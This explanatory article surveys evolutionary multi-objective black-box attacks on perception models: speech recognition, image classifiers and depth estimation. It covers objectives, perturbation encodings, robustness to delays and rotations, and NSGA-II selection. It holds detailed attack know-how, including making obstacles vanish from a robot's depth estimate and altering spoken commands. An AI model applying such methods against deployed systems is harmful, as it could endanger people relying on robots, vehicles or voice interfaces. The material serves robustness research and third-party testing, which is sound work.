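# Evolutionary multi-objective black-box attacks on perception models, from speech recognition to monocular depth estimation

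## What a query-only attack is, and why it has more than one objective

Evolutionary multi-objective black-box attacks are methods for finding inputs on which a perception model fails. A perception model is a machine-learning system that turns raw sensory data into a description, such as the name of the object in a photograph, the text of a spoken sentence, or the distance of everything in a camera's view. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, and the perturbation is the change added to the original input. The attacker cannot see the model's inner workings, but can submit altered inputs, read the outputs, and derive new alterations from the more successful ones. The attacker pursues at least two conflicting goals, usually a large error and a small perturbation.

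The error depends on the task. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a tiger cat for a bus after a slight change to the pixel values. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) added faint noise to recordings of single words so that a speech model mistook one word for another. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Daimo, Ono and Suzuki (2021) looked for perturbations that would make an object vanish from the depths a model predicts for every pixel of a single image. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong output and untargeted if any wrong output will do. *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a targeted example in which the system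 transcribes a spoken "Accelerate!" as "Decelerate!".

It is easy to tell whether a classifier's output is right or wrong, and the US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines adversarial examples in terms of classification alone. A transcript or a depth map, however, can be slightly wrong or badly wrong. According to Zhan and colleagues, speech researchers usually set a threshold on the word error rate (word substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the reference text) and count an attack as successful only if the error rate exceeds it. Success rates for tasks like these are therefore hard to interpret unless the threshold is also reported.

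### Gradients, surrogates and queries

An attacker who knows a neural network completely can compute its gradient, which describes how the network's error changes when each pixel or audio sample increases slightly. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, shifts every value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. NIST calls attacks with full knowledge white-box attacks and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

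In practice, gradients are out of reach mostly because companies seldom publish the weights of their commercial models. Computing a gradient also requires every step from input to output to be differentiable. Many speech models work on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of a sound's spectrum. Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, cite a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner that carries gradients through the layers that produce MFCCs, although Alzantot and colleagues argued in a paper from the same month that nobody could do this efficiently.

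Without the weights, an attacker can train or borrow a surrogate model, compute gradients on it, and hope the resulting example also fools the target. This requires less access to the target, but the attacker needs data like the target's training data. For depth models, according to Daimo and colleagues, the surrogate must also have a similar architecture.

An attacker can instead query the target model itself. Each query submits one input to the model, and in a query-only attack the attacker receives only the model's outputs for these queries. Many papers, including Daimo's, also call surrogate attacks "black-box". The evolutionary attacks are black-box in the stricter, query-only sense.

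Query-only attacks are useful for judging robustness because they only compare outputs, so hiding a model's gradients does not stop them. A developer can block gradient attacks by adding a component that is not differentiable, but the model may be as easy to fool as before. Brendel and colleagues observe that such easily averted attacks make it hard to tell whether a model is robust or the test was weak, and that this has led to premature claims of robustness. A query-only search that finds nothing does not prove robustness either, because it may have ended too early.

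### What the model returns

The difficulty of a query-only attack depends on what the model returns. An image classifier typically assigns each class a confidence score between 0 and 1. The attacker may see all the scores, only the top label and its score, or only the top label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) tests the last two cases as separate threat models, and NIST similarly distinguishes score-based from decision-based attacks.

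Scores help the attacker a great deal. If the score for "cat" falls from 0.97 to 0.95, the model still answers "cat", but the attacker knows that the last change helped. An attacker who sees only the label gets no such feedback until the label changes, but can still search. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from a perturbation so large that the model already errs, then shrinks it step by step, discarding every step that brings back the correct answer.

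Speech models fall on both sides of this line. The model that Alzantot and colleagues attacked sorts one-second clips into a handful of command words and gives each word a score, so attacking it is much like attacking an image classifier. Full automatic speech recognition returns a transcript. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that some services add confidence scores while others return only the final text, and that a provider can withhold the scores as a defence. Brendel and colleagues class a transcribed sentence as a final decision, like a top label.

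A transcript guides the search somewhat better than a label, since it can be wrong by one word or by five. But it changes in steps. Suppose a system transcribes a clip as "turn left at the lights". The attacker may try dozens of slightly different noises and get the same five words every time, until one of them turns "lights" into "light". Until the text changes, the attacker can't use it to tell which candidate is better. Zheng and colleagues, who used only final decisions, therefore treat the search as a discontinuous optimisation problem. Khare and colleagues also used only inputs and outputs. They called an earlier attack on whole sentences, which needed the network's last layer and its loss function, grey-box "at best".

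A depth model is the easier case for an attacker, even though its output comes without confidence scores. It returns an estimated distance for every pixel, and Daimo and colleagues point out that these continuous values are enough to guide a search by themselves. If a perturbation moves the estimated distance of a refrigerator from 2.00 to 2.03 metres, the change is too small to count as fooling the model, but the attacker can measure it and build on it. Withholding confidence scores is no defence here, because the attacker uses the depth estimates themselves, which the model has to output.

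### Search by evolution

An attacker who can see a model's outputs but not its gradients needs a search method that only has to compare results. Evolutionary algorithms meet this requirement, and Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) recommend them for black-box attacks for that reason in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*.

The algorithm starts from a population of some tens or hundreds of different perturbations of the same input, mostly random. It submits each perturbed input to the model and rates the outcome; this rating is called fitness. Selection gives candidates with better ratings a greater chance of contributing to the next generation. Crossover combines two or more of them into a child, for instance by averaging their noise or by taking some values from one parent and the rest from the other. Mutation adds a small random change, without which the population would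 soon run out of new variations. The algorithm then submits the children to the model, and the cycle repeats until an attack succeeds or the query budget runs out. The rating doesn't need to be smooth, but each new candidate requires at least one query.

The first attacks of this kind pursued a single objective. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used differential evolution without crossover. In this evolutionary algorithm, each child competes only with its own parent and replaces it if it rates better, which keeps the population diverse. Each candidate specifies the two coordinates of one pixel and its new red, green and blue values. In the tests on small images, its fitness is just the probability that the classifier assigns to the class the attacker wants. They attacked three networks with 500 images each, drawn from a version of the CIFAR-10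 photo collection that contains blurred, rotated and otherwise degraded pictures. Changing one pixel changed the answer for 63.53 to 72.85 per cent of the images, depending on the network. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, under tighter conditions, the range was only 22.60 to 35.20 per cent.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked speech-command models with a more conventional genetic algorithm, which used selection, crossover and mutation and took the target word's score as fitness. They tried to turn each of 500 clips into nine other words, and succeeded in 87 per cent of the 4,500 attempts against one model. Their 23 listeners still heard the original word in 89 per cent of the 1,500 clips they labelled. They described this as a "first of its kind" demonstration against a speech classifier, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*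 (2022) credits them with the first genetic-algorithm attack on speech recognition.

Neither attack's fitness function rewards a small perturbation. Both attacks keep it small with a fixed limit instead. Su and colleagues allowed only one pixel to change, to any colour, and Alzantot and colleagues confined the noise to the eight least significant bits of each 16-bit audio sample.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

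Searching under a fixed perturbation limit can show whether an attack exists within that limit, but not how much smaller the perturbation could have been or how much larger the error would become if the limit were slightly higher. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), a follow-up to the one-pixel attack, changes five pixels and adds a control on distortion to the fitness function. More generally, an attack can combine the two goals, a small perturbation and a large error, in a weighted sum. Daimo and colleagues object that someone has to tune the weights, and that choosing them in advance biases what the search finds.

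Four perturbations of one image, with invented numbers, illustrate the objection. They differ in size and in the score the classifier gives the correct label, and the attacker wants both to be low.

| Candidate | Score of the correct label | Size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 8 |
| B | 0.40 | 3 |
| C | 0.45 | 6 |
| D | 0.30 | 6 |

One candidate dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. (Khare and colleagues state only the first half of this definition, which, taken literally, would let two candidates with identical results dominate each other.) B dominates C because it is better on both objectives. D also dominates C because it has the same size and a lower score. None of A, B and D dominates another, since whichever is better on one objective is worse on the other. These three form the example's Pareto front, the set of candidates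 that the attacker cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

Suppose the attacker merges the columns by multiplying the score by 10 and adding the size. B then comes out best, with 7. With a factor of 20, A comes out best, with 10. Choosing the factor therefore decides the winner before anyone has looked at the trade-off. No factor ever selects D, although it is a good compromise, because it beats A only for factors below 10 and B only for factors above 30.

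Evolutionary multi-objective optimisation (EMO) improves a population of candidates against several objectives without merging them into one score. Because the algorithm keeps a population, a single run can produce a range of trade-offs. Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, see a benefit in choosing a perturbation after the run, while looking at the image, and in finding perturbations that alter more pixels than Su's attack but fewer than a gradient attack. They also replaced error and size with another pair of objectives, the number of altered pixels and the strength of the alteration.

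A Pareto front from such a run can contain many points without containing many successful attacks. Suzuki and colleagues, for example, included the unaltered image in the starting population of some runs. Because its perturbation is zero, it stays at the edge of the front until the run ends, even though it does not fool the model. The front may also differ from the true Pareto front, because it contains only the best candidates the search found. Suzuki and colleagues say they cannot guarantee a global optimum.

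### The first papers and their claims

In 2017, Su and colleagues suggested multi-objective differential evolution as a possible improvement on their own method. Khare and colleagues applied a multi-objective approach to speech in a preprint of November 2018, with one objective for the text and another for the similarity of the sound. In the July 2019 version, they claim only that, to their knowledge, nobody had used such a multi-objective fitness to generate adversarial audio before.

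In a preprint dated 30 December 2019, Suzuki and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to design adversarial examples by evolutionary multi-objective optimization (EMO), and say they knew of no study that had treated the objectives separately. The claim is wrong as worded, because the preprint by Khare and colleagues is more than a year older. Suzuki and colleagues do not cite it, so they had most likely not seen it. Their claim is more plausible if restricted to images.

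Two further papers came from the same group. Ishida and Ono (2020), in *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, returned to classifying speech commands. Daimo and colleagues claim the first attack on monocular depth estimation that uses black-box optimisation rather than a surrogate. Satoshi Ono of Kagoshima University is an author of all three EMO papers after Khare's, so agreement among them is not independent replication. Outside the group, the approach was far from standard. Qiu and colleagues, comparing three evolution strategies on image classifiers in 2021, still used a single objective and left combinations to future work.

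Daimo and colleagues concede that the amount of computation such an attack needs limits where it can be used, but they propose outside inspection as a use where this matters little. With the developer's permission, a third party can send many queries and look for weaknesses without seeing the network's internals. NIST describes keeping the number of queries down as the primary challenge of black-box attacks, and permission relaxes that constraint. Daimo and colleagues also expect a global search to find weaknesses that surrogate and boundary attacks miss, though this remains unconfirmed until someone compares the methods on the same model.

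## How the studies define the attack: objectives and perturbation encodings

Before the search starts, the attacker has to choose how to score a candidate perturbation and how to represent it. Scoring requires formulas for the model's error and the size of the perturbation. The representation is a list of numbers that the algorithm can combine and mutate. These numbers are the search variables, and the encoding is the rule that turns them into a perturbation. Both choices restrict what an attack can find. If an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the encoding may have been unable to produce a perturbation that would have fooled it.

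### Measuring the error

Khare and colleagues, who attacked full speech recognition, measure the error by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Write x for the recording, ρ for the perturbation and T for the transcript that the system returns. The untargeted attack has the objective

maximise f₁ = edit(T(x + ρ), T(x))

and the targeted attack, with t as the text the attacker wants, has the objective

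minimise f₁ = edit(T(x + ρ), t).

In one of Khare and colleagues' untargeted examples, the system transcribed the original clip as "the one you are blocking" and the altered clip as "the money of locking". Counted in words, the edit distance is four, because three words change and one disappears. The researchers do not specify whether they count words or letters, but the choice affects the search. Suppose the attacker wants "knights" and the transcript has moved from "lights" to "nights". The distance in letters falls, because only one letter is now missing, but the distance in words stays the same because the word is still wrong.

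The untargeted objective compares the system's transcripts of the original and perturbed clips, without using the speaker's actual words. The attacker therefore needs no reference text, but a perturbation can score well by correcting a transcription mistake. In another example, the speaker said "do you know what", but the system transcribed the original clip as "did you know that". A perturbation that produced the right words would count as a two-word error.

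An image classifier gives the attacker a number that changes in much finer steps. Suzuki and colleagues minimise

f₁ = P(C(I + ρ) = C(I))

where I is the original image, C is the class that the classifier chooses, and P is the confidence it assigns to the original class when it sees the perturbed image. For spoken commands, Ishida and Ono build on the same quantity.

Low confidence in the correct class does not guarantee an error. With ten classes, the correct one can have a confidence of only 0.18 and still rank first if the other nine have about 0.09 each. An error is guaranteed only when the confidence falls below one divided by the number of classes. Suzuki and colleagues required a confidence below 0.2 in an experiment with ten classes and below 0.4 in one with 1,000 classes, so a candidate that meets the threshold has probably fooled the classifier, but the predicted label has to be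 checked to be sure. In the experiments with 1,000 classes, they also counted closely related labels as correct, so an attack that changed the label from tabby to tiger cat or lynx did not count as a success.

Some later designs include the classifier's decision in the objective. For their untargeted attack, Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, subtract the highest score of any other class from the score of the correct class, so the result is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024), in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, subtract the second-highest confidence from the highest while the label stays the same. Once the label changes, their objective becomes the negative of the confidence in the new label. If the confidence is 0.41 for the original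 label "cat" and 0.40 for "dog", the value is 0.01, and if the two swap places, it drops to −0.41. This objective separates successful candidates from unsuccessful ones by a wide margin and, among the successful ones, ranks more confident mistakes as better.

If the model returns only a label, the attack has no such number to minimise. *EvolBA* (2024), a single-objective attack for this case, minimises perturbation size and treats misclassification as a pass-or-fail condition, penalising every candidate that the model still classifies correctly.

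For depth, Daimo and colleagues supply a target, a depth map of the scene as it would look without the object. They minimise the sum of the absolute differences between this map and the model's estimate,

f₁ = Σ |d_est(w, h) − d_target(w, h)|

where (w, h) runs over the pixels. Suppose a refrigerator stands 2 metres from the camera and the wall behind it 3 metres. If the estimate for the upper half of the refrigerator moves all the way back to the wall, the sum falls by half. It also falls by half if the whole refrigerator appears at 2.5 metres. For a robot these are different mistakes, since in one case part of the obstacle has vanished and in the other all of it is still there, but the objective rates them equally. The same sum guides the search of Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*,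 who come from Ono's group and project patterns of light onto a real object.

### Measuring the size

Studies usually measure the size of an image perturbation with a norm, a single number computed from all the individual changes. The L0 norm counts the values that changed. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Changing 10,000 values by 1 and changing a single value by 100 both give an L2 norm of 100, but the first has an L1 norm of 10,000 and an L0 norm of 10,000, while the second has an L1 norm of 100 and an L0 norm of 1.

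In their basic formulation Suzuki and colleagues leave the norm open, and Daimo and colleagues settle on L2. Suzuki and colleagues also set two norms against each other:

minimise f₁ = ‖ρ‖₀ and f₂ = ‖ρ‖₁, subject to P(C(I + ρ) = C(I)) < 0.2.

Here both objectives measure the size of the perturbation, and the model's error appears only in the constraint. The trade-off is between how many pixels change and how much they change.

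Other designs do not count changed pixels separately. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, first list three objectives: the confidence, the L0 norm and the L2 norm. They then drop the L0 norm, arguing that it is compatible with the L2 norm in some cases. The example with 10,000 values shows that the two norms are not always compatible.

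Williams and Li have a stronger reason for the same step. They let each colour channel of a pixel change only by −1, 0 or 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from clipping at the ends of the scale, the L2 norm is then the square root of the number of changed channel values, so lowering one lowers the other. They cap the number of changed pixels at 24 for CIFAR-10 and at 150 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They also rank any candidate that fools the model above one that does not, and if both fool it, they rank the smaller perturbation higher. Nearly every pair of candidates therefore has a clear winner, and the search ends with one preferred perturbation instead of the range of trade-offs that an ordinary EMO run would offer.

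For sound, both Khare and colleagues and Ishida and Ono use the MFCC distance,

‖MFCC(x + ρ) − MFCC(x)‖₂.

To compute MFCCs, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping windows. For each window, it measures the energy in a series of frequency bands that widen towards high pitches, roughly matching human hearing. It then takes the logarithms of these energies and condenses them into a small set of coefficients. Khare and colleagues use 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, which makes about 198 windows for a two-second clip. The MFCC distance is also an L2 norm, but it is computed on the coefficients instead of the audio samples.

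The attack by Kusakabe and colleagues has depth error as its only objective, with no term for the perturbation's size. The only limit on the perturbation is physical, because a projector can brighten a surface up to a point but cannot darken it or remove its colour.

### Errors that survive a rotation or a delay

A perturbation may fool a model only in the exact position where the search tested it. Suzuki and colleagues therefore looked for perturbed images that still fool the classifier when rotated by up to 60 degrees in either direction. Ishida and Ono adapted the idea to sound, because an attacker who plays a noise while someone else is speaking is unlikely to start it at the right moment. They allowed for the noise starting up to half a second early or late.

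Both studies minimise three objectives. With τ for a random transformation and P for the confidence in the correct class, they are

f₁ = mean of P over the transformations
f₂ = standard deviation of P over the transformations
f₃ = size of the perturbation.

A rotation τ turns the whole perturbed picture, so the model receives τ(I + ρ). A delay, by contrast, shifts only the noise ρ and leaves the speech S where it is, so the model receives S + τ(ρ).

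Earlier white-box work on robust adversarial examples minimised only the mean, but a low mean can hide a rare failure. Ishida and Ono test every candidate at nine lags. Suppose one candidate reduces confidence in the correct word to 0.30 at every lag, while another reduces it to 0.22 at eight lags but leaves it at 0.94 at the ninth. Both have a mean of 0.30, yet the second fails whenever the noise starts with that ninth lag. The standard deviation distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the first and about 0.23 for the second.

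An attacker could instead minimise the worst case, the highest of the nine values. Ishida and Ono object that this value is not smooth and does not reflect slight improvements. Suppose a mutation lowers the eight good values from 0.22 to 0.10 and leaves the ninth at 0.94. The mean falls to about 0.19, but the worst case stays the same, so a search guided by it would not favour the mutation. Their objection is slightly overstated, since a slight improvement at the worst lag would lower the worst case. But such a search still uses only one of every nine values it obtains.

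The mean and standard deviation together still bound the worst case. Among nine values, none can exceed the mean by more than √8, or about 2.83, standard deviations. In the example, the limit is 0.30 + 2.83 × 0.226 = 0.94, which equals the value at the bad lag. Lowering both objectives therefore lowers the limit for all tested lags, but it doesn't bound the values at lags in between.

The deviation is useless by itself because a noise of zero volume changes nothing at any lag. Its deviation and MFCC distance are both zero, so it stays on the front, as an unaltered image does. Suzuki and colleagues exclude the worst of such candidates by requiring the confidence in the correct class to be below 10 per cent without rotation and below 50 per cent on average.

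Ishida and Ono tested whether the second objective was useful on one clip of the word "down" and one speech-command model. They compared two perturbations with the same mean but different deviations. The one with the lower deviation misled the model at every lag from −0.5 to +0.5 seconds, while the other sometimes failed between about +0.2 and +0.4 seconds. This fits the argument for the second objective, but the evidence comes from a single pair of perturbations.

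With rotation, the objective can also count errors that the perturbation did not cause. The test image used by Suzuki and colleagues shows a frog, but their network classified the unperturbed image as a cat when they rotated it by −45 or −60 degrees. Confidence in "frog" was therefore already low at those angles, which lowers the mean regardless of the perturbation.

### Encoding the perturbation

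The simplest encoding has one variable for every number in the input. At the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, the two-second audio clips that Khare and colleagues give as an example have 32,000 variables. A CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072, and a 224 by 224 colour image, a usual input size for image classifiers, has 150,528.

Having this many variables makes evolutionary search hard because the possible combinations multiply with each variable, while the number of candidates the attacker can test stays the same. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary multi-objective algorithms converge poorly at this scale. Encodings with fewer variables avoid the problem by excluding some possible perturbations.

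One way to reduce the number of variables is to make neighbouring pixels share one. Suzuki and colleagues divide their 224 by 224 pixel images into squares of 3 by 3 pixels and change only the brightness of each square. This gives 75 squares in each direction, or 5,625 variables. Although they call this the direct method, it uses far fewer variables than the 50,176 needed to change each pixel's brightness separately.

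Their alternative uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes a small block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from a uniform grey to fine stripes and checks, and gives the strength of each as a coefficient. An 8 by 8 block has 64 pixels and 64 coefficients, so the transform alone does not reduce the number of values to search. The search reduces that number by designing a few patterns of coefficient changes and a map that assigns one of them, or none, to each block, rather than designing a separate change for every block.

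A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 28 × 28 = 784 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The map needs one variable per block, and each pattern adds 64. The total is therefore 784 + 64 = 848 variables for one pattern, 784 + 320 = 1,104 for five, and 784 + 640 = 1,424 for ten, as Suzuki and colleagues report. Even with ten patterns, the search has about a quarter of the variables of the direct method.

Daimo and colleagues keep the map and the shared patterns but drop the cosine transform. Their ten patterns are 8 by 8 grids of brightness changes applied directly to the pixels. They perturb only the surfaces of the target object, so the map covers only those blocks. The patterns take 640 variables, and the map adds one for each block of the object's texture. A texture of 160 by 80 pixels has 200 blocks, so it needs 840 variables, compared with 12,800 if each pixel had its own. Leaving the background unchanged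 also makes a physical version of the attack possible, since an attacker can paint or light an object more easily than a whole scene.

Other encodings select which pixels to change. Wang and colleagues encode the change to each channel value as an amount multiplied by a switch that is 0 or 1, so the search can easily leave most of the picture untouched by setting switches to 0. They also restrict the attack to the region that matters most for classification. Finding that region requires gradients, which a query-only attacker does not have, so they compute it on a surrogate model, a small network called SqueezeNet. The attack is therefore not strictly query-only, although they use the surrogate only to determine where changes are allowed. They report that the choice of surrogate made little difference.

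*PICA*, a companion paper by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), also skips every other pixel in a checkerboard pattern, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. This halves the number of variables, leaving at most 75,264 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels before the restriction to the important region. Williams and Li go furthest and store only a list of the changed pixels. Each entry has a location and three channel values, so 24 pixels take 96 numbers and 150 take 600.

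A smaller encoding can speed up the search but worsen the best perturbation available. Kusakabe and colleagues argue that the shared block patterns in earlier depth attacks restricted the variety of perturbations, so they return to one variable for each colour channel of each pixel in the target region. The population sizes they report, which depend on the number of variables, imply somewhere between 3,000 and 15,800 variables. This is practical because they use sep-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy for problems with many variables that learns how widely to vary each one. *EvolBA* uses the same algorithm to optimise every channel value of an image directly. However, Kusakabe and colleagues' comparison with the earlier method changes both the encoding and the algorithm, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from the patterns.

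With the cosine encoding, transforming a picture and transforming it back degrades it slightly, even if no coefficient has changed. The norm of the intended change would not include this damage, so Suzuki and colleagues measure the perturbation's size as the root mean square error (RMSE) between the original and the final picture, which is the typical difference per pixel. In these runs, even the candidate without any perturbation therefore has a size above zero.

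Neither multi-objective speech attack uses an encoding that reduces the number of variables. Ishida and Ono leave such an encoding to future work, so their search for one second of sound has eleven times as many variables as the ten-pattern image attack.

### The designs side by side

The table lists the objectives, constraints and encodings. Some counts follow by arithmetic from the image size or the settings in the paper.

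| Study | Output error | Perturbation size | Further objective | Constraint | Encoding | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khare and colleagues (speech recognition) | Edit distance | MFCC distance | None | None | One variable per audio sample | 32,000 for two seconds |
| Ishida and Ono (spoken commands) | Mean confidence in the correct class over lags | MFCC distance | Standard deviation over lags | None | One variable per audio sample | 16,000 for one second |
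| Suzuki and colleagues (error against size) | Confidence in the correct class | RMSE | None | Confidence below 0.4 | 3 × 3 squares, or DCT patterns and a map | 5,625, or 848 to 1,424 |
| Suzuki and colleagues (few against faint changes) | Only in the constraint | L0 norm and L1 norm | None | Confidence below 0.2 | One variable per channel value | 3,072 |
| Suzuki and colleagues (rotation) | Mean confidence over rotations | Norm of the perturbation | Standard deviation over rotations | Confidence below 0.1 unrotated, mean below 0.5 | One variable per channel value | 3,072 |
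| Daimo and colleagues (depth) | Absolute error to a target depth map | L2 norm | None | Changes only on the target object | Ten 8 × 8 patterns and a map | 640, plus one per block |
| Wang and colleagues (attention-guided) | Confidence in the correct class | L2 norm | L0 norm, dropped | Valid pixel values | Switch times amount, in the important region | At most 150,528 positions for 224 × 224 pixels, 268,203 for 299 × 299 |
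| Wang and colleagues (PICA) | Confidence in the correct class | L2 norm | None | Valid pixel values | Every other pixel in the important region | At most 75,264 for 224 × 224 pixels, about 134,000 for 299 × 299 |
| Williams and Li (images) | Margin to the best other class, or loss for the target class | L2 norm | L0 norm, covered by L2 | At most 24 or 150 changed pixels | List of pixels with values −1, 0 or 1 | 96 or 600 |
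| Bartlett and colleagues (images) | Gap between the top two confidences | Number of changed pixels | None | True label stays the same | Pixel values | Up to 150,528 |
| *EvolBA* (images, label only) | Only in the constraint | L2 norm | None | Label must change | One variable per channel value | 3 × width × height |
| Kusakabe and colleagues (depth, projected light) | Absolute error to a target depth map | None | None | Light can only brighten | One variable per colour channel and pixel | About 3,000 to 15,800 |

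All these designs compute an error from the model's outputs and search without the model's gradients. All but the one by Kusakabe and colleagues also include a term for the size of the perturbation. An attacker who moves to a new task can keep both this framework and the search algorithm, because the algorithm uses only variables and objective values.

The objective formulas do not transfer between tasks. Edit distance does not apply to depth maps, and a depth model has no correct class whose confidence could fall. The term for perturbation size and the transformation that a robust attack must survive also differ between sound and images. Encodings are somewhat easier to reuse. The map with shared patterns was adapted from image classification to depth estimation by removing only the cosine transform, because both tasks start from an image. Adapting it to sound would require finding out which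 patterns are worth sharing and how long the blocks should be.

### Whether people notice

The size term is meant to represent how noticeable a perturbation is. An L2 norm is a poor measure of this because it ignores where the changes are and how they are arranged. The two earlier perturbations, 10,000 values changed by 1 and a single value changed by 100, have the same norm. On a scale from 0 to 255, nobody would see the changes of 1, while the single change of 100 could show as a dot on a plain wall but be invisible in a patch of gravel.

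Counting changed pixels has the opposite weakness. Williams and Li illustrate it with Sparse-RS, an attack that limits the number of changed pixels but not how strongly they change. They compare its results with their own using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how closely two pictures match in local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. Sparse-RS scores 0.867 against 0.998 for their method in a CIFAR-10 example, and 0.963 against 0.991 in an ImageNet example. The two pictures were chosen as illustrations, but they show that a perturbation of few pixels can be conspicuous. Bartlett and colleagues make the converse point about the cosine encoding, where a small change in the coefficients still alters many pixels at once.

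Most judgements of how visible the image perturbations are come from the researchers themselves. Suzuki and colleagues describe the patterns of one DCT variant as less conspicuous. Wang and colleagues ran Suzuki's block method on ImageNet pictures and found visible noise across the whole image, while they called their own perturbations hard to perceive. Neither group had independent viewers compare the pictures. Kusakabe and colleagues, who left out the size term, say their perturbations are substantial and perceptible.

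MFCC distance matches perception better than a norm of the raw samples. Its frequency bands roughly follow human hearing, and the logarithm makes the same noise count for more in a pause than under a loud vowel, where it is harder to hear. But it adds up differences over the whole clip, much as the L2 norm does over an image. The distance is about 14 if all 198 windows of a two-second clip change by one unit, and also if only two windows change by 10 units each, which a listener might hear as a click.

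Khare and colleagues tested their adversarial clips on 27 listeners. When asked whether a clip sounded artificial or altered, 73 per cent called it natural and 27 per cent reported ticks in the background. Ticks would be expected if the search put strong changes into a few short stretches, although the study did not trace them to the MFCC distance. In a separate question, participants told original and altered clips apart only 50 per cent of the time, which Khare and colleagues equate with guessing.

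They report similarity as a correlation coefficient of 0.97 to 0.98 between the original and altered audio, rather than as the MFCC distance. If they correlated the waveforms, and if the added noise was unrelated to the speech, a correlation of 0.98 means the noise had about 4 per cent of the speech's energy, making it about 14 decibels quieter. Noise at this level is usually audible in a clean recording. However, the clips come from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, which volunteers record on their own devices, so background noise in the originals may have helped to mask the added noise.

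MFCC distance is also harder to interpret when the attacked system itself works on MFCCs. If it uses the same coefficients, a perturbation with an MFCC distance of zero cannot change the transcript, even if a person can hear it. The size term then measures the change in the model's input as much as it measures audibility, so part of the trade-off on the Pareto front does not depend on human hearing.

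Norms are also hard to compare between studies. The same change to every pixel gives an L2 norm seven times as large for a 224 by 224 image as for a 32 by 32 one, and the norm is 255 times as large if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1. RMSE removes the effect of image size but not of the range of pixel values.

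## How the search works: NSGA-II and MOEA/D

After choosing the objectives and the encoding, an attacker can use almost any EMO algorithm for the search. Suzuki et al. and Daimo et al. name NSGA-II and MOEA/D as options, then run MOEA/D. Ishida and Ono also run MOEA/D. Khare et al. run NSGA-II and a simpler multi-objective genetic algorithm.

An algorithm with one objective can rank its candidates from best to worst and keep the top half, but with two objectives, dominance leaves many pairs unranked. NSGA-II ranks candidates by dominance and breaks ties in favour of those in less crowded regions. MOEA/D gives each place in the population its own weighting of the objectives, so a single score decides which candidate holds that place.

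### One generation of NSGA-II

*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II. Each generation starts with N candidates. To choose each parent, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and takes the better one. It produces N children from pairs of parents by crossover and mutation, then pools them with the original candidates and keeps N of the 2N.

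To select the survivors, the algorithm sorts the pool into fronts. For each candidate, it counts how many others dominate it. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm then removes the first front's members from the other candidates' counts. Those whose counts fall to zero form the second front, and so on.

The table uses invented numbers to show a pool of four parents (P) and four children (Q) from an attack on speech recognition. The attacker wants many word errors and a small MFCC distance.

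| Candidate | Word errors | MFCC distance | Dominated by | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 2 | none | 1 | infinite |
| P2 | 1 | 4 | none | 1 | 0.8 |
| Q1 | 2 | 5 | none | 1 | 1.1 |
| Q2 | 3 | 10 | none | 1 | 1.2 |
| Q3 | 4 | 12 | none | 1 | infinite |
| Q4 | 2 | 9 | Q1 | 2 | |
| P3 | 1 | 7 | P2, Q1 | 2 | |
| P4 | 0 | 6 | P1, P2, Q1 | 2 | |

The algorithm fills the next generation front by front. Here the first front has five members for four places, so one has to go, and crowding distance decides which. For a candidate i within a front, it is

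d(i) = Σₘ |fₘ(next) − fₘ(previous)| / (fₘᵐᵃˣ − fₘᵐⁱⁿ)

where "next" and "previous" are the candidate's neighbours when the front is sorted by objective m. The denominator is the range of that objective, so that word errors and MFCC distances count on the same scale. P2 lies between P1 and Q1, which are two errors and three units of distance apart. With ranges of 4 and 10, its crowding distance is 2/4 + 3/10 = 0.8. The candidates at the two ends of the front receive an infinite value. A larger value means more empty space around a candidate, and the algorithm keeps the candidates with the largest values. It therefore drops P2, the most crowded, and P1, Q1, Q2 and Q3 survive. The random draws for parents in the next generation follow the same order: a lower front wins, and within a front the larger crowding distance wins.

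Because parents compete with their children, an unlucky mutation can't eliminate a good candidate. The infinite values also protect the quietest candidate and the one that causes the most errors.

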